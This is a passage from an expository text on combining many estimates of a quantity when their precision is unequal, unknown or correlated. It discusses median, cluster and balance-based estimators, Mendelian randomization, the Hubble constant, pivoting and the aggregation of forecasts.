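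In the earlier example of nine estimates with σ = 10 and one with σ = 100, the plain mean had a standard error of 10.4. The weights reduce it to 3.3. The bad estimate gets a hundredth of the weight of each good one, so it does no harm.

For normal errors, no unbiased rule has a smaller variance than this weighted mean, so it is the benchmark for everything that follows. But we can't compute it without knowing the σᵢ. Each source gives only one estimate, so we would have to work out n + 1 unknowns, θ and all the σᵢ, from n numbers. Even if we knew θ, a single estimate's distance from it would be a poor guide to that estimate's σᵢ.

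Suppose n = 10,000, with 50 informative estimates with σ = 1 and 9,950 noisy ones with σ = 1,000. The benchmark has a standard error of 0.14. The plain mean has a standard error of 10, ten times that of a single informative estimate. Its standard error grows in proportion to the noise, so if the noisy estimates had σ = 1,000,000, it would be about 10,000.

### How many informative estimates the median needs

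The median works only if the informative estimates outnumber the imbalance among the noisy ones. Suppose the noise is so wide that practically no noisy estimate falls near θ. The sorted list then consists of B noisy estimates on the low side, the m informative ones together in the middle, and A noisy ones on the high side. The median is one of the informative estimates if neither A nor B reaches n/2. Since A + B = n − m, this happens when

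|A − B| < m

Each noisy estimate is equally likely to fall above or below θ, independently of the others, so A − B, the number above minus the number below, has mean zero and standard deviation √(n − m). This is about √n when m, the number of informative estimates, is much smaller than n. With n = 10,000, it is about 100. The median then lands among the informative estimates about 38 percent of the time if there are 50 of them and about 95 percent of the time if there are 200.

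The required share of informative estimates shrinks as n grows. About 2√n of them are enough for a 95 percent chance of recovering the common value. That is 2 percent of 10,000 estimates and 0.2 percent of a million. The median can therefore work even when 98 percent of the estimates are noise. Its breakdown point is only one half because that figure covers the worst case, in which all the bad values lie on the same side.

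The median can land among the informative estimates and still be less accurate than their mean. With m = 200, an imbalance of 100 moves the median about 50 places from the middle of the informative group, to roughly the group's 75th percentile. The median's error is typically about 0.6, nine times the benchmark's 0.07. In general, the error is proportional to √n/m.

Louati proves upper and lower bounds on the median's error that have the same form when the errors are normal. Each estimate contributes a density of about 0.4/σᵢ at θ, so the earlier formula for the standard error of the median suggests an error of about

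1.25√n / Σ(1/σᵢ)

But this formula overstates how much very precise estimates reduce the median's error. Suppose 9,999 estimates have σ = 10 and one has σ = 0.0001. The precise one raises the sum from 1,000 to 11,000, and the formula's error falls from 0.125 to 0.011. The actual error hardly changes, because the precise estimate occupies only one place in the sorted list, and a typical surplus of estimates on one side of the true value shifts the median by 50 places. For this reason, Louati's bounds leave out the smallest σᵢ, with the number left out proportional to √n. The benchmark, by contrast, would use the one precise estimate almost exclusively.

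The constants in the two bounds are far apart. For n = 10,000 and a 5 percent chance of a larger error, the upper bound leaves out the 507 most precise estimates and the lower bound only 8. The √n threshold therefore describes how the requirement grows with n, not the exact number of estimates that the median ignores. Louati also shows that, for any σᵢ, the median's bound is at most a constant factor times the typical error of the plain mean.

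Liang and Yuan analysed a widely used rule that starts with a guess and an interval around it. If an estimate falls outside the interval, the rule moves it to the nearest end, then averages all the estimates to get a new guess. It repeats this with ever narrower intervals. This rule also needs somewhat more than √n informative estimates.

### Looking for a cluster

The 50 informative estimates in the example all lie within a few units of θ, while the noisy ones are spread over thousands of units. Chernoff's 1964 method for finding the peak of a distribution also suits this problem. It slides a window of fixed width along the line, finds the position where the window contains the most estimates, and returns the window's midpoint.

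A window 2 units wide centred on θ contains about 34 informative estimates and 8 noisy ones. Windows far from θ contain about 8 noisy ones, give or take 3, and even the fullest of these windows is unlikely to contain more than about 25. The densest window therefore lies near θ and usually gives an answer within about 1 unit of it. The median of the same estimates is typically off by about 8 units.

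The width has to be chosen well. A window 0.02 wide contains fewer than one estimate on average, even at θ, so the densest window is somewhere else, where estimates happen to fall close together. A window 2,000 wide contains thousands of noisy estimates, which hide the cluster, and the midpoint of the densest window is typically off by about 50. The right width depends on the σᵢ, which are unknown.

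Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues (2020), in *On Mean Estimation for Heteroscedastic Random Variables*, solved this by combining the densest window with the median. Their rule uses ranks to construct an interval around the median that very probably contains θ, then finds the densest window of every width up to the length of that interval. It accepts a window only if the window contains clearly more estimates than any other of the same width some distance away. Each accepted window gives a wider interval around its midpoint that should contain θ, and the rule returns the middle of the intersection of these intervals. If it accepts no window, it uses the interval around the median instead.

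Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this rule is as accurate as the better of the median and the densest window of the best width. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which the estimates have standard deviations 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The median's error grows roughly like √n, while the combined rule's grows only like log n. The benchmark's standard error levels off at about 0.78 as n grows, because the later estimates add almost nothing to Σ(1/σᵢ²).

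The densest window is less precise than the mean even when every estimate is equally good. If we shift a window centered on θ by a small distance Δ, measured in units of σ, it loses some estimates at one end and gains almost as many at the other, because the error curve is equally high at both ends. The expected net loss is only about nΔ², while the random variation in the difference is about √(nΔ). These are equal when Δ is about n^(−1/3), so the window can't locate θ more precisely than that. With σ = 10 and a million estimates, its error is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the mean.

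### Looking for balance

*Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (Compton and Valiant, 2023) compares the two halves of a window instead of counting all the estimates in it. The halves contain about the same number of estimates when the window is centred at θ, but their numbers differ by about nΔ when it is centred Δ away. The random variation is about √n, so the comparison detects a shift as small as n^(−1/2), the same order as the standard error of the mean.

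Balance alone isn't enough, because the two halves of a window far from θ, where the estimates are spread evenly, also contain similar numbers. Compton and Valiant therefore test a candidate value c in two steps:

1. They centre the window at c − Δ and check that the right half contains clearly more estimates than the left.
2. They centre it at c + Δ and check that the left half contains clearly more than the right.

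If c passes both tests, θ very probably lies within Δ of it. If θ were more than Δ below c, the window centred at c − Δ would be above θ, where estimates become rarer with distance from θ. Its left half should then contain more estimates than its right, so the first test would very probably fail.

In the running example, take c = θ, Δ = 1 and halves 2 units wide. With the window centred at θ − 1, the left half contains about 16 estimates and the right half about 42. The random variation in the difference is about 8, so the imbalance is easy to see. In a region with only noise, each half would contain about 8 estimates. The full method tries many widths and values of Δ, chosen from the gaps between the estimates, and combines the intervals from all the tests that succeed.

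This method needs only about n^(1/4) informative estimates. The reason is clearest when all the noisy estimates have the same standard deviation, S. About n/S of them fall near θ, give or take √(n/S), so m informative estimates stand out if m is larger than √(n/S), which means that S is larger than n/m². If S is smaller, the informative estimates don't stand out, but the median is accurate enough. Its error is about S/√n, which is at most √n/m², and this is at most 1 when m is at least n^(1/4).

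For m between n^(1/4) and n, the error of Compton and Valiant's estimator is about (n/m⁴)^(1/6). Liang and Yuan had already proved that no rule that doesn't use the σᵢ can beat these rates, except perhaps when nearly all the estimates are informative. The table gives the rates for n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Informative estimates | Median | Best rule that doesn't know the σᵢ | Weighted mean that does |
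|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no limit | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 50 | no limit | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table doesn't reliably predict actual errors, because the logarithmic factors it omits can be large. With 10 informative estimates among 10,000 and S = 1,000, a window 2 units wide at θ contains about 15 estimates, 7 informative and 8 noisy. But the window has more than a thousand other positions, and several of them will contain 15 or more estimates by luck, so 10 informative estimates are not enough here. The logarithmic factors account for this large number of positions.

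*Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (Compton and Schramm, 2026) extends the search for balance to regression, which estimates d coefficients at once, such as the effects of d features of a house on its price. Its method needs roughly d^(3/4)n^(1/4) informative observations, while traditional methods need about √n even for a few coefficients. However, the theorem multiplies this requirement by an even larger factor than before, the fifth power of a logarithm. For n = 10,000 this factor is more than 66,000, so the theorem requires more informative observations than there are observations in total. Even for a single coefficient, the requirement can't be met until n passes half a billion. The method may work for much smaller n than the theorem covers.

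The problem becomes much easier if each source estimates two numbers with the same precision, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a star. In the running example, about 8 of the 9,950 noisy sources give an estimate within 1 unit of the true value in a given coordinate, but the expected number that do so in both is less than 0.01. Compton and Valiant prove that two coordinates are enough to come close to the benchmark, apart from the contribution of the most precise source.

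### Estimating the mix of qualities

The whole list of estimates contains a good deal of information about how common each σ is, even though no σᵢ can be worked out from its one estimate. Han, Shetty and Shkrob (2026), in *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation*, treat the estimates as if each came from a normal curve centred on θ, with a σ drawn at random from an unknown distribution G. They then look for the θ and G that make the observed estimates most probable. Estimating a distribution like G from the data, instead of assuming it, is called empirical Bayes.

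Setting the slope of the log-probability to zero shows that the best θ is a weighted mean, in which the weight of each estimate is the average of 1/σ² given its distance from θ. Suppose the method has correctly found that 0.5 percent of the estimates have σ = 1 and the rest have σ = 1,000. An estimate exactly at θ then has an 83 percent chance of being informative, and a weight of 0.83. At a distance of 2 the weight is 0.40, and at a distance of 5 it is about 0.00002. These weights are as close to the benchmark's as the method can get without knowing which estimate has which σ.

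The weights depend on θ, and θ depends on the weights, so the calculation alternates between them. It starts from the median, finds the best G for that value, then the best θ for that G, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This can get stuck at a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Han and colleagues have not proved that the procedure avoids this, though it worked well in their experiments.

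Han and colleagues prove that the θ with the best fit achieves Compton and Valiant's rates for every m, up to logarithmic factors, even when m is unknown. The proof requires lower and upper limits on the σᵢ. Without a lower limit, the method could place θ exactly on one estimate and give that estimate a σ of zero, which makes the fit infinitely good. The limits can be loose, because they affect the error only through the logarithm of their ratio. In their experiments, Han and colleagues set no limits and still got good results.

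The method was tested on 150 simulated data sets for each setting, with the informative σᵢ drawn between 0.7 and 1 and the others between 1 and 150. With either n^(1/3) or √n informative estimates, the method had a smaller average error than both the median and Liang and Yuan's rule. In another test, where 1 percent of the estimates had σ = 1 and the rest had σ = 30, it did almost as well as a method given the true G. These experiments all used normal errors, as the method assumes, so they don't show how well it works with other kinds.

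### Gene variants as estimates

Medical researchers face a similar problem in Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genes to find out what causes a disease. People with high cholesterol may differ from others in diet, income and much else, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what cholesterol itself does. But people inherit gene variants more or less at random. If a variant raises cholesterol and affects the heart in no other way, comparing people with and without it resembles a lifelong randomized trial.

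Each variant gives an estimate of the same causal effect, equal to the variant's effect on the disease divided by its effect on cholesterol. If a variant raises cholesterol by 0.1 standard deviations and the log odds of heart disease by 0.05, its estimate is 0.5. Researchers in this field know the standard error σᵢ of each estimate and usually weight the estimates by 1/σᵢ².

Some variants are invalid, often because they also affect the disease by another route. An invalid variant's estimate may be very precise, but it is centred on the wrong value, and collecting more data brings it closer to that value. A single invalid variant is enough to bias the weighted mean.

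Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, proposed a weighted median, the point in the sorted estimates with half of the total weight on each side. Suppose five variants give 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, with 30, 25, 15, 15 and 15 percent of the weight. The plain median is 0.50 and the weighted mean is 0.56. Their formula for the weighted median interpolates between the second and third estimates and gives 0.47. With enough data, the weighted median approaches the true effect if more than half of the weight belongs to valid variants.

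Simulations of the weighted median used 25 variants, 20,000 people and a true effect of zero. In one test, each variant had a 30 percent chance of being invalid. The invalid variants all pushed the estimate up, but those with larger effects on the exposure (in this example, cholesterol) did not push it up more. The weighted mean wrongly found an effect in 70 percent of the data sets and the weighted median in 25 percent. In a second test, the invalid variants acted through a common cause of the exposure and the disease, and the weighted mean wrongly found an effect in 94 percent of the data sets and the weighted median in 84 percent. These invalid variants also had larger effects on the exposure, so they received more weight, and 30 percent of the variants could supply more than half of the total weight.

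Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, look for a cluster of estimates instead. They place a small bell curve on each estimate, add the curves together and take the highest peak as the answer. With unlimited data, this mode-based estimate is correct if the valid variants form the largest group that agrees on one value, even if they are a minority. If two of eight variants are valid, the peak is at the true effect when the other six all have different wrong values, but it moves to a wrong value if three of the six share it. Burgess, Zuber and colleagues (2018), in *Modal-based estimation via heterogeneity-penalized weighting*, call this the "plurality of valid instruments" assumption and use it in another method, which averages over many subsets of the variants.

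Hartwig and colleagues simulated 30 variants and 100,000 people, again with a true effect of zero. The table shows how often each rule wrongly found an effect, which should happen about 5 percent of the time. The mode-based estimate here gives every variant the same weight.

| Invalid variants | How they affect the disease | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Mode-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
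| 20% | directly | 49% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 40% | directly | 95% | 51% | 3% |
| 60% | directly | 99.9% | 95% | 63% |
| 20% | through a common cause | 97% | 44% | 1.3% |
| 40% | through a common cause | 100% | 97% | 4% |
| 60% | through a common cause | 100% | 100% | 45% |

The mode-based estimate holds up much longer than the other two, but it fails well before its theoretical limit. At 60 percent, the valid variants were still the largest group that agreed on one value, but with limited data, estimates from invalid variants that are only slightly wrong blend into the valid cluster and shift its peak towards their values.

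The mode-based estimate gives up precision for robustness. When every variant was valid and the true effect was 0.1, the weighted mean detected the effect in 99.8 percent of the data sets with the smallest samples, the weighted median in 95 percent and the mode-based estimate in 59 percent. Slob and Burgess (2020) compared nine methods in simulations in *A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data*. The contamination mixture method, which models the estimates as a mixture of valid and invalid ones, had the smallest average squared error.

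These methods also gave different answers on real cholesterol data from 185 variants. For LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, the weighted mean, weighted median and weighted mode-based estimate were all between 0.46 and 0.49, indicating that a higher level raises the risk of heart disease. For HDL, the "good" cholesterol, the weighted mean was −0.25, which suggests that a higher level protects the heart. But the weighted median was −0.07 and the weighted mode-based estimate −0.003, both compatible with no effect. Randomised trials of treatments that raise HDL also point to no worthwhile benefit. The plain median, which ignores the precision of the variants, was −0.27, so the median was close to zero only when weighted.

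### When the cluster is a mistake

The estimates in a tight cluster may agree on a wrong value. Suppose 60 of the noisy sources in the running example had copied the same figure from a website, and that figure was 500 units above θ. The densest window would then contain those 60 estimates instead of the 42 around θ, and the rule would return the copied figure. The copies would also look like the most precise estimates, because they match exactly. Cluster-based rules rely on errors being independent, and shared mistakes violate that assumption.

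Bowden and colleagues found a similar failure when they simulated a version of the weighted median that reduces the weight of variants whose estimates lie far from the weighted mean. It helped when few variants were invalid and those acted through a common cause. But when 30 percent of the variants were invalid and acted directly, it raised the rate of false findings from 25 to 36 percent. The invalid variants often agreed with one another, so the rule kept them and cut the weight of the valid ones.

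Real data may contain two clusters of similar size. When Hartwig and colleagues studied whether uric acid in the blood causes heart disease, the estimates from 31 variants formed two peaks, which separated clearly only when the bell curves were a quarter of the usual width. The peak closer to zero was only slightly higher, so the choice between them rested on a small difference. The *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (2023) warn that robust methods work best when faults affect individual variants sporadically, and less well when a fault affects every variant, as differences in ancestry between the people in a study can.

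Independent, unbiased estimates can still cluster in the wrong place if their errors are skewed. The gaps between the Geiger counter's clicks average 100 seconds, but short gaps are the most common. With enough gaps, the densest 10-second window runs from 0 to 10 seconds, and its midpoint is 5 seconds. The search for a balanced window has the same limitation, because Compton and Valiant's argument requires every estimate to have a symmetric distribution with its peak at θ.

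## What if the estimates share their errors?

Take the earlier list of seven estimates (94, 96, 98, 99, 101, 103 and 123) and suppose that everyone had used a scale that reads 5 too high. Each estimate goes up by 5, so the mean rises from 102 to 107 and the median from 99 to 104. In general, if b is the shared error, then

estimate = θ + b + individual error

An error b shared by all n estimates shifts their mean by b, because it adds nb to the sum and dividing by n leaves b. It also shifts the median by b, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change their order. The same goes for the trimmed mean, Huber's rule, median of means and any other rule whose result shifts by b when every estimate does.

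A shared error b shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change and nobody can discover b by studying the list. Collecting more estimates doesn't help, because the interval found by counting how many estimates fall on each side of a candidate value narrows around θ + b until it excludes the true value θ.

Gott and colleagues use an extreme example, the mass of Pluto, to show that the median can fail. Astronomers first estimated the mass from Pluto's supposed pull on Neptune. They had Neptune's orbit slightly wrong and mistook the discrepancy for Pluto's influence, so many of their estimates were larger than the mass of the Earth. After the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon, they could accurately measure the mass of the pair, which is about 0.0025 Earth masses. The median of 60 published values is 0.7 Earth masses, about 280 times too high, and its 95 percent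 limits are 0.1 and 1.0.

The median of the 28 values from after 1950 is 0.00246, almost exactly right, while their mean is 0.157. The later list still contained bad values, but they were no longer the majority. Gott and colleagues note that the trend over time would have been a strong warning even to someone who had never heard of the problem with Neptune.

### What correlated estimates are worth

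Usually only part of the error is shared. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, which is the average of the product e₁e₂ divided by σ². In the earlier derivation of σ²/n, the n(n − 1) products averaged zero because the errors were independent. With correlated errors each product averages ρσ², so

variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth:

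m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.2, 100 estimates are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence for normal errors and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an additional expert whose errors correlate with the others' usually adds very little.

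| Number of estimates | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 4.98 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because the variance of the mean has two parts, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, and only the second shrinks as n grows. With σ = 10, ρ = 0.2 and n = 100, the first part is 20 and the second is 0.8, so the standard error of the mean is 4.56. If the errors are normal, the standard error of the median is 4.61. For 100 independent estimates, the standard errors were 1.00 and 1.25, so once the errors are even moderately correlated, it hardly matters whether one uses the mean or the median.

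The usual standard error is far too small here because the spread of the 100 estimates reflects only their individual errors. It comes out at about 0.89 instead of 4.56, so a nominal 95 percent interval contains θ about 30 percent of the time. People who influence one another can produce this false precision, as the Zurich students did when they saw each other's answers.

Estimates with a different source of error add far more information than additional ones from the same source. Suppose the 100 estimates come from two schools of 50, whose shared errors are independent of each other. The shared part of the mean's variance falls from 20 to 10, and the 100 estimates are as informative as 9.3 independent ones. With ten schools of ten, they are as informative as about 36. If 99 estimates come from one school and one from another, the single estimate should get about 17 percent of the weight,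 but the plain mean gives it 1 percent.

### Why experts err together

Experts often have similar training and work from the same data. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's estimate as a weighted average of the available clues, such as medical tests, plus random error. Two experts who see the same clues and weight them identically differ only by their random errors. If two experts each rely on a single, different clue, their estimates still correlate as strongly as the two clues do. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between clues has the largest effect on the correlation between experts' estimates.

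In the same model, greater random error makes the experts' errors less correlated but doesn't improve their average. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the shared variance is 20 and the individual variance is 80. If the individual variance rises to 380, ρ falls to 0.05 and the limit on m rises from 5 to 20, but each estimate is much worse and the variance of the mean still can't fall below 20.

Broomell and Budescu also collected measured correlations. They were 0.60 on average among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast how many pages *Time* magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports. These figures can't all go straight into the formula, because estimates that follow the same true values can correlate even when their errors don't. For example, if the true values vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 10, and two judges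 make independent errors with the same standard deviation, their estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, averaged the forecasts of thousands of random groups of each size, drawn from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. A single growth forecast typically missed by 4.3 percentage points (as an annual rate), the average of five by 4.0 and the average of 15 by 3.9. For inflation the figures were 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first five to ten forecasters, although the survey has about 40.

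Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula also works when the correlations are unequal, as long as we average over all groups of a given size. Each pair of forecasters then appears equally often, so only the average variance and the average covariance matter. Particular groups can do much better or worse than the average group. Part of the shared error comes from events after the forecasts, so no choice of forecasters could have removed it.

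### The Hubble constant

Astronomers' estimates of the Hubble constant show how hard it is to allow for a shared error of unknown size. For the 331 values in the 1999 catalogue, the mean was 80 and the median was 67, give or take 2 by counting the values on either side of it. Ten values from before 1958 caused most of the difference. They were too high because Edwin Hubble had mistaken clouds of glowing gas for bright stars and others had repeated his error. Without those ten, the mean falls to 68, but the median stays at 67 because an error shared by only 3 percent of the values can't move it much.

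Gott and colleagues found another possible error that up to 279 of the 331 values could share. To measure the Hubble constant, astronomers divide the speed at which a galaxy is receding by its distance. Most methods for finding that distance depend on the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to ours, and on Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their true brightness. If the Cloud is closer than astronomers assumed, every distance that depends on it is too large, and every resulting value of the Hubble constant is too small.

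Gott and colleagues estimated the size of the shared error from 38 recent measurements of the distance to the Cloud. They sorted the measurements into 11 methods, took the median of each, and found the uncertainty by counting how many of the 11 medians fell on each side of a possible distance. That uncertainty would shift a value of the Hubble constant by 8 to 10 percent in either direction. Since it affects at most 84 percent of the list, they allowed about 7.5 percent for the median, or 5 units. This allowance is probably larger than that one error requires, because the calculation assumes that all 279 values used the same distance to the Cloud, and some astronomers used a shorter one.

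Chen and Ratra (2011), in *Median statistics and the Hubble constant*, repeated the analysis on the final version of the catalogue, which had 553 values. The median was 68, with limits of 67 and 69. Many of the values were far from independent, since 111 came from a category that includes papers summarising earlier results. One research group, led by Allan Sandage, contributed 71 values with a median of 55, and counting how many of those 71 fall on each side of a candidate value gives limits of 55 and 57. Another, associated with Gérard de Vaucouleurs, contributed 21 values with a median of 95. Each group kept getting roughly the same answer, so its repeated estimates were little evidence that the answer was right.

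Chen and Ratra therefore reduced the list to 18 medians, one for each method of measurement. Counting sides among these gave limits of 64 and 75, a width of 11, so they reported 68 ± 5.5. A list of 18 gives a wider interval than a list of 553. To find out how much of the width came from the shorter list, they shuffled the 553 values at random into 18 groups of the same sizes. In 100 shuffles, the typical width was 5 and the largest was 10, so the methods differ by more than chance would explain.

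Chen and Ratra were "pretty sure" that the 18 medians are independent. That is doubtful, because many of the methods rely on Cepheids and the Large Magellanic Cloud. A mistake in that calibration would move most of the 18 medians together, so the spread between them would not reveal it. They acknowledged that a shift common to the whole list would make the median wrong, but thought this unlikely for the Hubble constant.

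Since then the stated errors have become much smaller, and the disagreement has become sharper. A 2026 local measurement, based on distances to relatively nearby galaxies, gives 73.50 ± 0.81. The early-universe value, derived from the Planck satellite's observations of the oldest light in the universe, is 67.4 ± 0.5. If the errors are independent and correctly stated, the gap of 6.1 has a standard error of √(0.81² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.95. The two values are then 6.4 standard errors apart, which is far too much for chance to explain.

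No rule for combining the two values resolves the disagreement. Their mean, which is also their median, is 70.45, and neither measurement supports it. Weighting them by 1/σ² gives 69.1 with a stated error of 0.4. Using each measurement's own standard error, that is 5.5 standard errors below the local value and 3.4 above the early one. The weighted mean assumes that both measurements are unbiased estimates of the same number, and apparently at least one of them isn't.

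Scientists don't yet know whether one of the methods contains an unrecognised shared error or the standard model of cosmology is incomplete. They use that model to calculate today's expansion rate from the oldest light, so a gap in it would make the early value wrong even if the satellite's data were perfect. The old medians are closer to 67.4, but they can't settle the question because Chen and Ratra's range, 62.5 to 73.5, includes both values. Repeating either kind of measurement would mostly reduce its stated error. A method that relies on neither the local distance calibrations nor the cosmological model would be more informative.

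### When everyone knows the same thing

People's estimates can share an error even if each person reasons perfectly well. Suppose judges estimate how many people will come to a festival. Everyone knows that 50,000 came last year, and each judge also knows how tickets are selling at one office. The true number will be 100,000, and the offices' figures point to 100,000 on average. Each judge gives a weight of 0.4 to last year's figure and 0.6 to the private one. Write s for the public information and w for its weight. The average of many judges then settles at

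ws + (1 − w)θ = 0.4 × 50,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 80,000

The private errors cancel, but the public figure is the same in every estimate and keeps its full weight.

The weight of 0.4 may be the right one for each judge. If last year's figure is typically off by 50,000 and one office's figure by 41,000, a weight of 0.4 minimises a single judge's squared error, by the earlier formula for combining an average with prior knowledge. But for someone who could see the private figures of 100 judges, the best weight on last year's attendance would be less than 1 percent. The average gives it 40 percent because it counts the same evidence 100 times. When each judge uses the best weight, the correlation between the judges' errors equals w, so the crowd's average is at most as accurate as the average of 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent judges.

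The person combining the estimates often cannot remove s from the average because they know neither s nor w. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each judge for an estimate and a guess at the other judges' average estimate. The method, called pivoting, uses the guesses to separate shared from private information.

In the festival example, a judge whose best guess at the truth is x expects the other judges' private figures to average x, and so predicts that their estimates will average ws + (1 − w)x. Averaged over all the judges, this prediction is 0.4 × 50,000 + 0.6 × 80,000 = 68,000. Their average estimate is 80,000, which is 12,000 higher. This difference points away from the public information and towards the truth.

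The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average by this difference, to 92,000. It reduces the error from w(s − θ) to w²(s − θ), here from 20,000 to 8,000. A full correction would divide the difference by 1 − w, which gives 80,000 + 12,000/0.6 = 100,000, but that requires knowing w. Doubling the difference would be exactly right if w were 0.5, but here it overshoots to 104,000. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) argues for a larger correction than the minimal one.

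Pivoting requires the private information to be right on average, because it can't remove an error that the private figures share too. The judges must also have a good idea of what the others know and how they will use it. If every judge assumes that the others will give the same estimate as their own, the average prediction equals the average estimate and the correction does nothing. If the judges expect the others to be more optimistic than they are, and predict an average of 90,000, minimal pivoting moves the answer from 80,000 to 70,000, further from the truth.

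In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll tested minimal pivoting in three experiments, one with controlled information and two with real forecasts. The data suggest that it can significantly outperform the plain average. In one setting, people estimated how often a biased coin would land on one side. Pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed the same way.

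### What averaging does to forecasts of world events

A person's forecast can be wrong because of systematic error, random error, or a lack of relevant knowledge. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) call these bias, noise and partial information. Their Bias-Information-Noise model measures how much each contributes. They applied it to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership within four months.

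Satopää and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Among people without training, 30 days before the outcome was known, averaging the probabilities improved the score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. The net improvement was 0.05. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people helped only a little, mostly by reducing noise further.

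The bias arises because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Noise in a forecast near 1 mostly pushes it down, and noise in a forecast near 0 mostly pushes it up, so the average is too close to 0.5. Trimming the extreme forecasts almost eliminated this bias for the untrained group. Averaging on an unbounded scale and converting the result back to a probability also removed most of the bias.

The loss of information is harder to repair. Suppose an event has an even chance, and two forecasters each have a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the chance to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The mean and the median of the forecasts are both 80 percent, which would be right only if the forecasters had the same evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that if forecasters use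 different information accurately, no rule whose result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts makes full use of that information in practice.

The regularized Bayesian aggregator, a more elaborate rule in the study by Satopää and colleagues, estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement is due to different information. It can move the combined forecast further from 0.5 than the average is. The rule improved accuracy by reducing bias and noise and by using more information, with about half of the gain coming from reducing noise. But it did worse than the average on the unlimited scale when almost all the forecasters belonged to the same team. Teammates have already shared what they know, so their disagreements are mostly noise, and the rule treats some of that noise as information.

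These components are estimates from a model that assumes normally distributed signals and equally skilled forecasters within each group. The finding that averaging mainly reduces noise concerns probabilities of events, so the gains may differ in size for estimates of a number.

### What remains true without independence

One guarantee for the mean holds whatever the errors are, including when they are biased or correlated. Write x̄ for the mean of the estimates xᵢ. Then

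average of (xᵢ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − x̄ + x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − θ)²

The cross term vanishes because the distances xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero. The squared error of the mean therefore equals the average squared error of the estimates minus their variance. Since the variance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean never exceeds that average.

For the list of seven, with θ = 100, the average squared error is 85.1 and the spread is 81.1. The difference, 4, is the squared error of the mean. If everyone had copied the estimate 103, the spread would be zero and the mean would have the same error as each estimate.

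The same identity applies to Brier scores, with the outcome, 0 or 1, in place of θ. The net gain from averaging probabilities equals the variance of the forecasts, so a gain of 0.05 corresponds to forecasts with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If all the forecasters agree, averaging gains nothing, whether they are right or have all made the same mistake.

The guarantee compares the mean only with the average member of the group, and a few terrible estimates can make the average member's error easy to beat. In the list of seven, the estimate of 123 accounts for 529 of the total squared error of 596. Two of the seven estimates, 99 and 101, were closer to θ than the mean was.

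The median has a weaker guarantee. Its squared error is at most twice the average squared error, because at least half of the estimates are at least as far from θ as the median is. If 51 of 101 people are 10 too high and the other 50 are exactly right, the median's squared error is 100 and the average squared error is about 50.5. The mean is about 5 too high, so its squared error is about 25.5.
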